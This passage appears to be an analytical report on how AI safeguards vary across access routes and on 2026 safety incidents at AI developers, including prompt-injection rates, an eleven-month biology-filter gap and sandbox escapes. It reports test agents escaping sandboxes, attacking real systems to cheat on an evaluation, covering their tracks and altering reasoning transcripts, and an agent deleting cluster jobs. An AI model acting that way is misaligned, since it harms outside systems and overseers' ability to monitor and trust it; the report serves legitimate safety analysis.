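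Sometimes a safeguard belongs to one product and doesn't carry over to other interfaces. AI Forensics' *(S)elected Moderation* reports that Gemini's website had safeguards for election questions but its API did not. The same investigation found large gaps within a single product, Microsoft's Copilot, which declined 90% of questions about the EU elections in English but only 28% in German.

### Why testers can't rebuild the app through the API

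If system prompts cause the differences, an outside tester could in principle test the app by copying its prompt into an API request. Anthropic's experience gives some reason to expect this to work. In the tests Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests, compared with the API without a system prompt. Anthropic had also relied on updates to that prompt to fix most of the weaknesses in Fable 5's conversations about suicide and self-harm, while it worked on a training fix for later models.

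*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems in their apps and through their APIs. The researchers ran nine benchmarks five times each on every system, using fresh browser sessions and sending app and API requests within seconds of each other. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery, but not refusals. All seven systems scored lower in the app, by an average of 3.4 percentage points.

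Wang and colleagues then gave the API system prompts that people had extracted from the apps and published. This made the API's answers vary from run to run about as much as the app's, but the average gap in accuracy for the five systems with known prompts only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These averages ignore direction, which is why they exceed 3.4.) Changing the sampling settings, which control how random the answers are, made no significant difference to accuracy either. The published prompts may have been out of date, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the app and the API ran exactly the same weights, which customers can't confirm either.

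A difference of a few points on school mathematics hardly matters for safety. The bias benchmark results are more worrying, because GPT 5.4 Thinking scored better than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but worse in the app. Anyone who used the API scores to choose the less biased model for the app would have chosen the wrong one.

The largest gaps between interfaces are in flattery, which matters for the kind of conversation that Kirgis and colleagues studied. In disputes between two people, Claude Haiku 4.5 was more likely to side with whoever was asking in the app than through the API, by 28.4 points. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, found the same tendency across 57,000 answers. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were more flattering overall in their apps, while DeepSeek was more flattering through the API. When the researchers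 presented both sides of a dispute separately, DeepSeek told both parties that they were in the right 82.3% of the time through the API and 43% in the app.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) ran a similar test of whether models endorse a pseudo-scientific claim, and again the safer interface depended on the model. On its scale, where higher scores mean more endorsement, GPT-4.1 scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. Neither the app nor the API is safer as a general rule, and for most of these behaviours, the only way to know how an interface performs is to test it.

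### Attacks on agents, surface by surface

Developers have published their own comparisons for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. In February 2026, Anthropic reported separate results for Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, computer use (where the model operates a desktop with a mouse and keyboard) and web browsing.

According to VentureBeat, attacks in the coding environment never succeeded, even with 200 attempts and no added safeguards. In computer use, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. With 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary of a later Anthropic report, gives rates for browsing of 80.41% without safeguards and 7.43% with them.

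These tests differ in design, so the surfaces aren't strictly comparable. Even so, nobody would have predicted the other results from the coding result alone. The added safeguards also helped far more with browsing than with computer use. Anthropic says browsers are exposed because attackers can hide instructions in many places, including advertisements and scripts, and because a browser agent can take many actions once those instructions mislead it.

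Better models have closed most of this gap. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos Preview, the successor in that summary, succeeded in 0.43% of single attempts in computer use and 0.68% of browsing attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. When a protection is in the model's weights and works on every surface, each surface depends less on its own safeguards.

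Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 in September 2026 in its coding agent and in computer use, with the production safeguards switched off. The model helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. An interface without those safeguards therefore loses more protection with this model than it did with earlier ones.

### Grok's picture editing in January 2026

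Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people inside the social network X and also has its own app and website. Around the start of 2026, users on X got it to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or even less clothing. On January 9, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request pictures from Grok's account on the network. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12. Two days later, X announced that the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for anyone, including paying subscribers.

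Journalists who then tried the separate Grok app reportedly still got such pictures from it. They could post the pictures on X themselves.

The limit on X probably did some good. The worst part of the episode was that the altered pictures appeared as public replies, often right under the woman's own post, and someone using the separate app has to go to more trouble to humiliate her in the same way. But X had restricted only one place where people could ask for the pictures, and they could still make them by downloading the app.

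### The leakage argument and complete mediation

The Grok case fits a general argument against product-limited safeguards:

1. People can reach the same capability by several routes.
2. The routes differ in how well safeguards protect them.
3. People who want to misuse the capability can move to another route.
4. So the least guarded route sets the protection of the whole system.

Computer security has a rule against such gaps, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder called complete mediation in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). A system should check that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were also suspicious of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

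For an AI developer, the object is a dangerous capability and an access is any request that might draw on it. The analogy is imperfect because an operating system can look up whether a user may open a file, while a classifier has to guess what a request is for. If Tarn, the invented developer, followed the rule, it would have full route coverage, but its topic coverage would not change.

Complete mediation also doesn't require every route to be equally strict. A vetted biologist can get an unfiltered answer without breaking the rule, as long as Tarn checked that she was entitled to it, so the rule leaves room for trusted access. Tarn's reseller route does violate the rule, because no weapons check runs there and nobody decided that its users were entitled to go without one.

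### Staying put and switching, in numbers

Suppose 1,000 people each want one harmful answer from Tarn's model, and each starts on one of four routes. The block rates for these routes are invented and include the model's own refusals.

| Route | People who start there | Share blocked | People who get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat app | 600 | 95% | 30 |
| API | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| Voice mode | 100 | 80% | 20 |
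| Cloud reseller | 100 | 30% | 70 |

If everybody stays put, 140 people get an answer, half of them through the reseller. The other three routes block 830 people between them. Now let a share $s$ of those 830 try the reseller once, where 70% of requests get through. The number who get an answer is

$$140 + 830 \times s \times 0.7.$$

If 40% of them switch, that comes to about 372. If all of them do, it is 721.

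The last figure is slightly worse than the leakage argument implies. The reseller alone lets through 700 in 1,000, and another 21 get through because people have two chances. Those 21 depend on the assumption that the routes fail independently. In practice, all four routes use the same refusal training, so a request that gets past one will often get past another. If every request that succeeds in the app would also succeed at the reseller, the total is 700.

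Tarn has money for one improvement. It could raise the app's block rate from 95% to 99%, or the reseller's from 30% to 80%.

| People who get an answer | Nobody switches | 40% switch | Everyone switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 140 | 372 | 721 |
| Better app | 116 | 355 | 714 |
| Better reseller | 90 | 156 | 256 |

The reseller is the better investment in every column, even though six times as many people start in the app. When nobody switches, the two options are fairly close, and Tarn might reasonably prefer the app if improving it were much cheaper. Once people switch, improving the app does almost no good.

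### Who switches, and what it costs them

The speaker in the story about the stairs isn't looking for a laxer interface. Somebody with a head injury may be using voice because typing is too hard, and won't know that the typed version would have mentioned a doctor. The "nobody switches" column is the right one for people like this, and each route matters in proportion to how many of them use it. The leakage argument doesn't apply to them, and a developer that fixed only its least guarded route could leave most of them no better off.

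People who deliberately misuse a system may switch interfaces to avoid a safeguard, and the effort this takes varies greatly. Moving from X to the Grok app takes a few minutes. An API requires payment details and some ability to program, and a cloud reseller may expect its customer to be a business. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss the work factor, which compares the effort needed to get around a protection with the attacker's resources. They thought it applied only imperfectly to computers, because attackers can often defeat a protection only indirectly, for example by searching for a mistake in its implementation, and it is very hard to estimate how long such a search will take.

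Having to install something may be enough to deter a bored teenager, but opening a second account is little extra work for a group that plans to spend months on a weapon. The share of users who switch is therefore likely to be highest where the harm is greatest, which makes the leakage argument strongest for the topics on which developers already have classifiers. For example, the platform behind the mosquito-borne virus project sent its refused requests to a competitor's model.

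That example also shows the limits of the argument that the least guarded route sets the level of protection. The competitor is another route to a similar capability, as is an open model on a laptop, so the argument implies that no company's safeguards achieve anything until every company has them. Few people on either side believe that. Making misuse slower and more awkward does stop some of it, and anyone who accepts this about rival companies should also accept it, to a lesser degree, about a developer's own routes, though Tarn can close its own gaps without anyone else's agreement.

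### When the open route is a worse one

The first premise holds more often for cloud resellers than for other surfaces. Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* lists Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds among the places offering Fable 5.2, so customers there get the current model.

Voice is a much poorer route for some purposes. For example, 300 lines of exploit code are of little use when read aloud. A fallback to an older model can also make the open route less useful, as it seems to have done for the bird flu researcher.

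Suppose the answers from Tarn's reseller are half as useful because it sells last year's model. The 232 answers that switchers get when 40% move are then worth 116 full ones. That reduction is well worth having, but the reseller still adds more than the app and the API let through together when nobody switches.

Counting people who get one answer each can also understate the problem. An API lets a program send thousands of requests, try variations automatically and connect the model to other tools, so it is more useful than the chat app to someone who wants to attack computer networks. If it is also less guarded, one person who switches to it may get thousands of answers.

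### Getting caught along the way

When Tarn's app blocks a request, Tarn learns something about the account that made it. If the same person asks the same question through the API a minute later, Tarn can connect the two attempts. The leakage argument depends on each attempt being independent of the last, which is true only if nobody compares them.

Detection counts for most when a project needs many answers. Suppose that a would-be attacker needs 30 answers and that each request has a 5% chance of exposing the account, independently of the others. The chance of getting through all 30 unnoticed is

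$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21.$$

Even a route that blocks nothing can be a bad choice for a long project if the developer monitors it. Someone who alters a single photograph, though, has a 95% chance of getting away with it.

But the developer has to be able to see the route. Using a different name and payment card is often enough to keep two accounts from being linked, and when the second account is with a reseller, Tarn may never learn that it exists. Tarn can't read the reseller's traffic, so it has no chance of noticing a request made there, even after 30 of them.

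## Use outside the products: contractors, testers and staff

In the table for Tarn, the invented developer, the reseller and internal research were the two routes without a weapons classifier. Tarn runs its internal research on its own computers. Real developers have several internal routes like this. Contractors rate a model's answers, outside groups test what it can do, engineers have it write code, and it does practice tasks during training. Customers never use these routes, so the safeguards built for a product don't necessarily run on them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed serious failures on such routes.

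### Eleven months without a biology filter

Developers train models partly on human feedback. People talk to a model or compare its answers, and the developer trains it towards the answers they prefer. The people who give Anthropic this feedback mostly come from outside vendors and reach Claude through separate platforms. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of catastrophic risks, describes what went wrong on those platforms.

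Anthropic first released a model with biological-weapons classifiers in May 2025. From then until April 2026, the classifiers blocked nothing on the feedback platforms. According to The Next Web, roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,660 per person. The vast majority of these workers could hold open-ended conversations, so they could have asked about pathogens, which a worker who only picks the better of two answers has little chance to do.

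The models' refusal training still applied, but anyone with a working jailbreak would have met no second layer.

The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the workers. Anthropic wrote that many vendors had no screening that could stop "even CB-1 threat actors", its term for people with limited resources who want a known chemical or biological weapon. It added that a vendor would probably have hired such a person before April 2026. A job in red-teaming, which involves provoking harmful answers, would have given that person enough access.

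The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists manual vetting of users who are exempt from its classifiers as one of the company's protections. All the feedback workers were exempt in practice, though not formally.

### One setting that turned off two safeguards

When a classifier flags an exchange, the system normally blocks it and records the flag for later review by software or staff. Traffic from the feedback platforms carried a setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the recording. As a result, no flag from these platforms reached a reviewer.

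Red-teamers have a sensible reason to turn off blocking. To check whether Claude will explain something dangerous, they need to see the answer, which a classifier would cut off. But they don't need to stop the system from recording flags. If it had kept recording them, reviewers would probably have noticed flags from feedback workers fairly soon and asked why the system hadn't blocked those exchanges.

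This also helps explain why the gap lasted so long. Nobody complains about a missing filter, as users do about one that blocks too much, and the record that might have revealed the problem was missing too. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) was as troubled by how long such mistakes last and how widely they apply as by the mistakes themselves.

### Reading the transcripts afterwards

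Anthropic still had transcripts, so it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent in the affected period for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate red-teaming, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). Employees then reviewed those 62 by hand, along with a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. None showed clear signs of worrying misuse, but a handful were potentially useful for both good and bad purposes.

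That is reassuring about the 62 conversations. It says much less about whatever Sonnet 5 passed over, because reading flagged transcripts reveals false alarms and not misses. For comparison, the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. At that rate it would have refused about

$$133{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0005 = 66{,}500$$

exchanges on the feedback platforms. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, since one transcript can contain many exchanges and contractors don't write like customers. Still, the difference suggests that the review looked for something considerably worse than what normally triggers a block.

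Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, links this to the company's usual assumption that a weapons project would need weeks of help. But a worker could have spread a project over dozens of short conversations, and with an average of 2,660 exchanges each, many workers must have used Claude for a long time.

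A better reason for optimism is that hardly anyone can have known the filters were off. An attacker would have had to take a job with a vendor in the hope that they were, and then ask incriminating questions on a platform that kept transcripts. So Anthropic is probably right that no harm resulted, but that was partly luck.

### The corrected rating for February

Anthropic published its February report while the gap was still open. In it, the company rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". It has since revised that rating to low. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now acknowledges that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

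The omission is surprising because Anthropic meant the report to assess the company's activities as a whole, and it covered every model, including those that only staff could use. But a feedback platform is easy to miss in a model-by-model check, because it adds a new route to an existing model.

Anthropic concluded that there is now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Another disclosure in the August report supports this. According to thezvi, Anthropic's filters for keeping certain research transcripts out of Claude's training data had failed for several model generations without anyone noticing. A data filter differs from a weapons classifier, but in both cases people believed a control was working when it was not. If someone claimed to have beaten Anthropic's classifiers, thezvi would now suspect they had found a way around them rather than a jailbreak that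 got through.

### How contractors got a key to Mythos Preview

Anthropic learned of the second incident on the platforms in April 2026 through an outside tip. The company confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, the credential a program uses to send requests to a model. They then used models unrelated to their assigned work.

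This access lasted several weeks. For about two of them, it included Claude Mythos Preview, which ran there with no blocking classifiers for biology. Officially, only members of Project Glasswing could use that model.

Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day. Nobody took model weights or reached customer data. ai.rud.is adds that the access ran through the vendor's environment, not the API that customers use. Anthropic checked the logs and rated the risk low. thezvi agrees that biological misuse is unlikely and would worry more about distillation.

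The ninety-minute response to the tip was fast, but the contractors had already had access for weeks. On a route without classifiers, a key is most of the protection, and anyone who obtains it can use whatever models it unlocks.

### Tests that reached real computers

In the incidents above, the worry was what people might do with a model. In July 2026, the models themselves did damage when they attacked systems outside the hacking exercises testers had given them.

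OpenAI made the first disclosure, on July 21. Its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an internal evaluation. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test. The company had monitoring, but it did not flag what the agents were doing. According to a letter from the US congressman Greg Casar (2026), OpenAI's report acknowledges that a team saw the agents communicating without authorisation in late May, but nobody escalated it.

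Anthropic began to search its records on July 23 and disclosed three incidents a week later. The earliest dated from April and had gone undetected for about three months. The models were running without the classifiers that stop customers from using Claude to develop malware or write exploits, and without the safety monitoring that Anthropic uses on public versions. Only the configuration of a test environment run by an outside partner was meant to keep the models away from real computers, and that configuration was wrong. Anthropic conceded that it had largely relied on this single layer of defence.

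The UK AI Security Institute had a similar incident in its own testing at the end of July. It had given the models internet access on purpose. The institute ran one challenge 122 times on several models, and in ten of those runs models took a total of 19 actions against real targets. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

| Test | Product safeguards missing | What failed |
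|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal evaluation | Safeguards that OpenAI chose not to enable | Models found an unknown flaw in a sealed sandbox; monitoring missed it |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Cyber classifiers and the monitoring on public versions | An outside partner's environment was connected to the internet by mistake |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber classifiers | Models with permitted internet access went beyond the exercise |

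Anthropic told Casar that its production safeguards "would have prevented the behavior identified in these three incidents". Casar objected that nobody outside the company can check this while Anthropic withholds the logs. The claim is plausible because the classifiers are built to block this kind of activity, but Anthropic has an interest in people believing it, and Casar is right that outsiders haven't tested it. Even if the claim is true, that doesn't mean Anthropic should have left the safeguards on.

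### Why testers turn safeguards off

A test with the classifiers running mostly measures the classifiers. Suppose Tarn's new model can complete 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and its cyber classifier stops 95% of attempts. Somebody who tests the finished product will find that it completes

$$0.80 \times 0.05 = 0.04,$$

or 4% of the tasks. A feeble model with no classifier at all might also score 4%. Tarn needs to know which of the two it has built, because a thief who stole the weights, or a user with a good jailbreak, would get the 80% model.

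Decisions about who can use a model also depend on such tests. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to Glasswing partners because evaluations before release had indicated a large jump in offensive ability. If the company had run those evaluations with the filters on, it might have missed the jump and sold the model to everyone.

This is a strong argument for switching off any safeguard that blocks the ability under test, during the test and for the people running it. It doesn't justify much more, because logging doesn't change a model's score, and a closed network doesn't either unless the task needs the internet. The argument hardly applies to the feedback platforms, because most of the 50,000 workers, unlike the red-teamers, presumably had no reason to see dangerous answers.

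Live supervision is a harder case, because a monitor that ends a run can change the result, for example by stopping a model that was on its way to a legitimate solution. The problem is worse in training, where a model that loses reward whenever a monitor flags it may learn to avoid the monitor. Anthropic modified its training monitor for this reason.

### What testers use instead

After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of rules. Anthropic says it also follows the rules internally.

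By default, a cyber evaluation now has to run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection is to the model's own API, and the API keys stay outside the sandbox. The tester has to verify all this before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond its task.

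Before the real runs, the tester asks the model to look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape from it, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. The tester also confirms that the exercise has a solution, because agents given an impossible task, such as one whose target is offline, often look for another way to finish it.

The prompt has to list the permitted targets and actions, and it should phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open, which would make "You do not have internet access" false. In the July incidents, the prompts given to Anthropic's models falsely stated that they had no internet access. When the models found evidence of a real connection, they may have interpreted it as consistent with a simulation. In one case, the invented target also had the same name as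 a real website.

Finally, a monitor checks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic against the scope of the exercise. If the model goes outside the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

These rules cover testers, but outside partners with access to Mythos 5 also use it without cyber safeguards. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing companion rules for these partners.

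A more drastic substitute is to simulate the outside world. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, then tested it in scenarios modelled partly on the summer's incidents. Another language model made up the result of every action, so the model being tested could "attack" a company without reaching a real computer. The model trained to cheat tried to break out and attack simulated systems, while Anthropic's production models behaved much less badly in the same scenarios. However, production models had already attacked real systems in July, so good behaviour in a simulation is limited evidence of what a model will do elsewhere.

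### Judging whether the substitutes are equivalent

In a product, a classifier stops users from getting dangerous help. When a sealed sandbox replaces the classifier in a test, it keeps the model away from outsiders' computers, but the tester still gets the exploit code. How well the sandbox substitutes for the classifier therefore depends on the tester's own security and intentions.

A sandbox gives almost no protection against biological risks, because the danger is in text that a person can read and remember. Vetting people and keeping records are the useful substitutes. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, the vendors' vetting was inadequate and the setting had stopped flagged exchanges from being recorded, so only the raw transcripts were left.

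For cyber tests, one obvious way to judge a sandbox is to run it for a while and see whether anything escapes. But rare failures make this a poor test. According to Casar, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs when it reported its three incidents, which works out at one incident per 47,000 runs. That is only a rough rate, because Casar complains that Anthropic never specified which models and evaluations those runs covered. If it's about right, the chance of seeing at least one incident in a trial of 1,000 runs is

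$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{47{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000} \approx 0.02.$$

So a tester could run a badly configured environment 1,000 times and have a 98% chance of seeing no sign of the problem. Checking directly whether the sandbox has an internet connection takes a few minutes and would have revealed the mistake before the first run. The rate also depends heavily on the set-up. In the UK institute's challenge, about one run in twelve led to action against a real target.

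Anthropic searched its own records for other failures and found no case in its recent internal evaluations in which a model broke out of its sandbox software to reach something outside. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, reports that a much bigger search later found four cyber evaluations in which models had reached the open internet, all built by the same outside partner. It's good news that the problem seems to come from one supplier, but that supplier's work let models out in four evaluations before anyone noticed.

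Correct configuration isn't sufficient either. OpenAI's sandbox was sealed, but its models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. thezvi argues that developers should assume an AI can escape its sandbox, and treat an attempt as a critical failure in itself. On that view, live monitoring matters more than the sandbox. There is still little evidence that monitoring works. In February and March, a staff member at METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic has since fixed some of them, and plans to work with METR on an independent review of the July incidents, which would be better evidence than the company's own searches.

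### What OpenAI and Anthropic extended

OpenAI paused some of the work in which its most advanced models could run code or use the internet. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) describes the controls OpenAI announced on August 18, which include sandboxing, network isolation and continuous security testing. OpenAI also began requiring enhanced monitoring for advanced models that can use external tools. Classifiers flag suspicious activity for automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

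That is much faster than weeks or months, but a fast agent can do a lot of damage in half an hour. Anthropic's new classifier for evaluations blocks an action before it runs if a model probes its environment aggressively, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. It also ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking this early may interrupt more legitimate tests, but such interruptions are presumably easier to accept in a laboratory than in a product.

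Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. It paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a similar classifier for them. By the end of August, most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or an updated classifier.

In late September OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months. So the controls it had announced in August didn't prevent every escape.

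### Staff agents and a model that only staff can use

An employee's agent can do harm that the employee never intended, even though employees are easier to trust than anonymous customers and their employer can discipline them. At Anthropic, an employee whose AI use wasn't monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of some old instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped the usual permission checks. These agents weren't monitored either, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs on the cluster.

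Anthropic found out because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record. New controls would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. But when Anthropic published the August report, its offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters. Two weeks later it said it had expanded this monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use, although for much internal traffic the monitors covered only a sample.

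Staff can also use models that nobody outside the company has tested. Anthropic's "Model 2", which it doesn't plan to release, is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and hasn't gone through the full set of tests that precede a public release. Anthropic formally reviewed the model before employees started using it, and at first allowed it only in places with better controls. thezvi welcomes the review but questions why it is so much shorter than the one before a public launch, since internal use may be more dangerous. An internal model can work on the company's own code and computing clusters, which customers' chatbots can't reach.

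### Chan and Manning's criticism

Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at GovAI, raised the general problem at a press briefing in Washington on September 29. They had just published a paper on AI that speeds up its own development. Their co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Chan and Manning spent most of their time at the briefing on failures that had already happened.

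According to Gioino, Chan said that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan thought running models with cyber safeguards off might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but didn't name one. He also suspected that the evaluations companies publish before a release don't represent how the companies use the model.

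Both companies had already acknowledged that safeguards were off during the July tests. Chan's remark about internal safeguards is too sweeping for October, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both added monitoring and isolation by then. His point about testing is better supported. Model 2 is an example of a very capable model used internally without the full tests, and Anthropic's own risk assessment had not covered the feedback platforms at all.

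The researchers' most awkward point for the companies is that the records and tools used to check what happened may be unreliable. Manning said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had tried to cover their tracks and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". Anthropic relied on an AI reviewer, Sonnet 5, to search eleven months of contractors' conversations for biological misuse. Those contractors had no obvious way to tamper with the transcripts, so the task was easier than in the Hugging Face case. But a person would still have to read a sample of the conversations that Sonnet 5 did not flag to find out how much it missed.

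## How developers define and measure coverage

Nobody can check a company's claim that its model is protected against biological misuse until the company says which model it means, which safeguard it uses, which access routes that safeguard covers, and how often it works.

Anthropic's ASL-3 Deployment Standard, the part of its AI Safety Level 3 protections that deals with misuse, has seven criteria. Anthropic presented its evidence for each one in its May 2025 report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

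| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show | What it made public |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | It has mapped the ways someone could use the model for catastrophic harm | A summary, without the details |
| Defence in depth | It has several layers, each designed to catch what earlier ones miss | Refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, and ways to learn of jailbreaks that beat both |
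| Red-teaming | Realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get very dangerous help consistently | Results of attacks on earlier and pre-release classifiers |
| Rapid remediation | It finds and fixes jailbreaks before they add much to the danger | A response plan and a retraining test |
| Monitoring | It has decided in advance what evidence would show acceptable risk, and when to check | A list of things to watch |
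| Trusted users | Other controls give equivalent assurance where it lifts safeguards | A short description of its vetting |
| Third-party environments | Models on partners' servers meet the same criteria | Nothing |

### What the criteria can and can't establish

The red-teaming criterion applies to "any generally accessible systems", so a jailbreak that worked reliably on one public surface would be enough to violate it. But Anthropic's evidence is about its classifiers. In one exercise, 405 invited attackers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on an early version, and none found a jailbreak that got the model to answer most of the questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. That is good evidence about the classifier, but it can't show whether the classifier was connected to every route to the model.

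The words "generally accessible" also exclude staff and testers. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company decided in October 2024 to require intensive red-teaming only for general-access systems. It instead required a combination of access controls and monitoring for internal use, safety testing, and sufficiently trusted users.

The monitoring criterion comes closest to requiring a forecast that could turn out wrong. Most of the signals on Anthropic's list, such as leaked credentials or areas of concern that the classifiers miss, have no number attached. But elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would generally be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. If outsiders could find such jailbreaks on most days, they would know the forecast was wrong. Anthropic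 also said it would treat a period when its output classifiers were down and harmful requests got answers as somewhat worse than a period with a jailbreak in circulation.

The price of a jailbreak is another measurable signal. Anthropic paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of universal jailbreaks. Attackers in its public challenge had needed about 50 hours on average, so the top reward came to $520 an hour. Anthropic planned to watch black markets for higher prices, because sellers who can earn more there have less reason to report a jailbreak.

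Anthropic withheld its detailed evidence on threat models and third-party environments. Keeping the threat models secret makes sense, since a list of the most likely paths to a weapon would help someone build one. For third-party environments, the company cited confidentiality. That omission matters more for judging how far the safeguards extend, because this is the only criterion devoted to other companies' servers. Anthropic states that its real-time classifiers are consistent across partner environments, but outsiders can't see the documents behind that statement.

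### Keeping the list of surfaces current

A model can meet all seven criteria in May and fail them in June because the company has added a voice mode or signed up another reseller. Anthropic therefore gave itself several continuing duties:

- It would keep an inventory of its deployed models across surfaces, and assess whether it could still provide real-time classifiers, access controls, offline monitoring and rapid response.
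- It would keep testing whether its safeguards perform consistently across product surfaces.
- Its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, would review the safeguards before Anthropic deployed a new model or put an existing one on a new product surface. The same went for any new form of access that makes safeguards harder to enforce, such as fine-tuning.
- If a change could materially weaken the argument for the safeguards, the officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days.
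- Anthropic would reassess the whole argument at least once a year.

An inventory helps a developer notice an empty cell in a table like the one for Tarn, the invented developer. Anthropic's feedback platforms ran for eleven months without a biology filter, which was a failure of inventory more than of the classifiers. The wording of the duties may have contributed, because the consistency tests and the review before launch were for "product surfaces", and a platform where contractors rate answers isn't a product.

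The inventory also has to list models separately, because a company's protections can differ between models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk assessment named Claude Sonnet 4 as the most capable model that had only the company's older and less extensive protections. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections therefore did not cover Sonnet 4, even though it was on sale and widely used at the time.

### What the current policy keeps

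The current version of the policy doesn't restate the seven criteria or the duty to keep an inventory by surface. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain the ASL-3 protections, including classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". Someone with access to the old and new classifiers could check this by running the same attacks on both. Anthropic makes no equally specific promise about which routes the classifiers run on, though it would be hard for the company to claim it had maintained the protections if it dropped them from a major surface.

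In place of the criteria, the policy recommends that a developer make a strong argument. For known chemical and biological weapons, the argument has to show that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the developer's products or stolen model weights. Once AI can automate research, the argument also has to account for internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the products. Anthropic's own plan for that stage includes an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps logs of all critical AI development work and uses AI to search them for problems.

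Reporting has partly replaced the upkeep duties. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the company must either follow the practices the report describes or track and report noteworthy deviations. Readers can therefore learn about a gap after the fact, as they did with the feedback platforms, but only if Anthropic has found it.

It is easier to notice when a company breaks a precise rule than when it fails to make a strong argument. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. But Anthropic extended that deadline to six months because the shorter one had led to lower-quality evaluations, so the precise rule wasn't necessarily a good one. It now considers fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints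 than to retain commitments it won't follow, but says the value of this change depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react.

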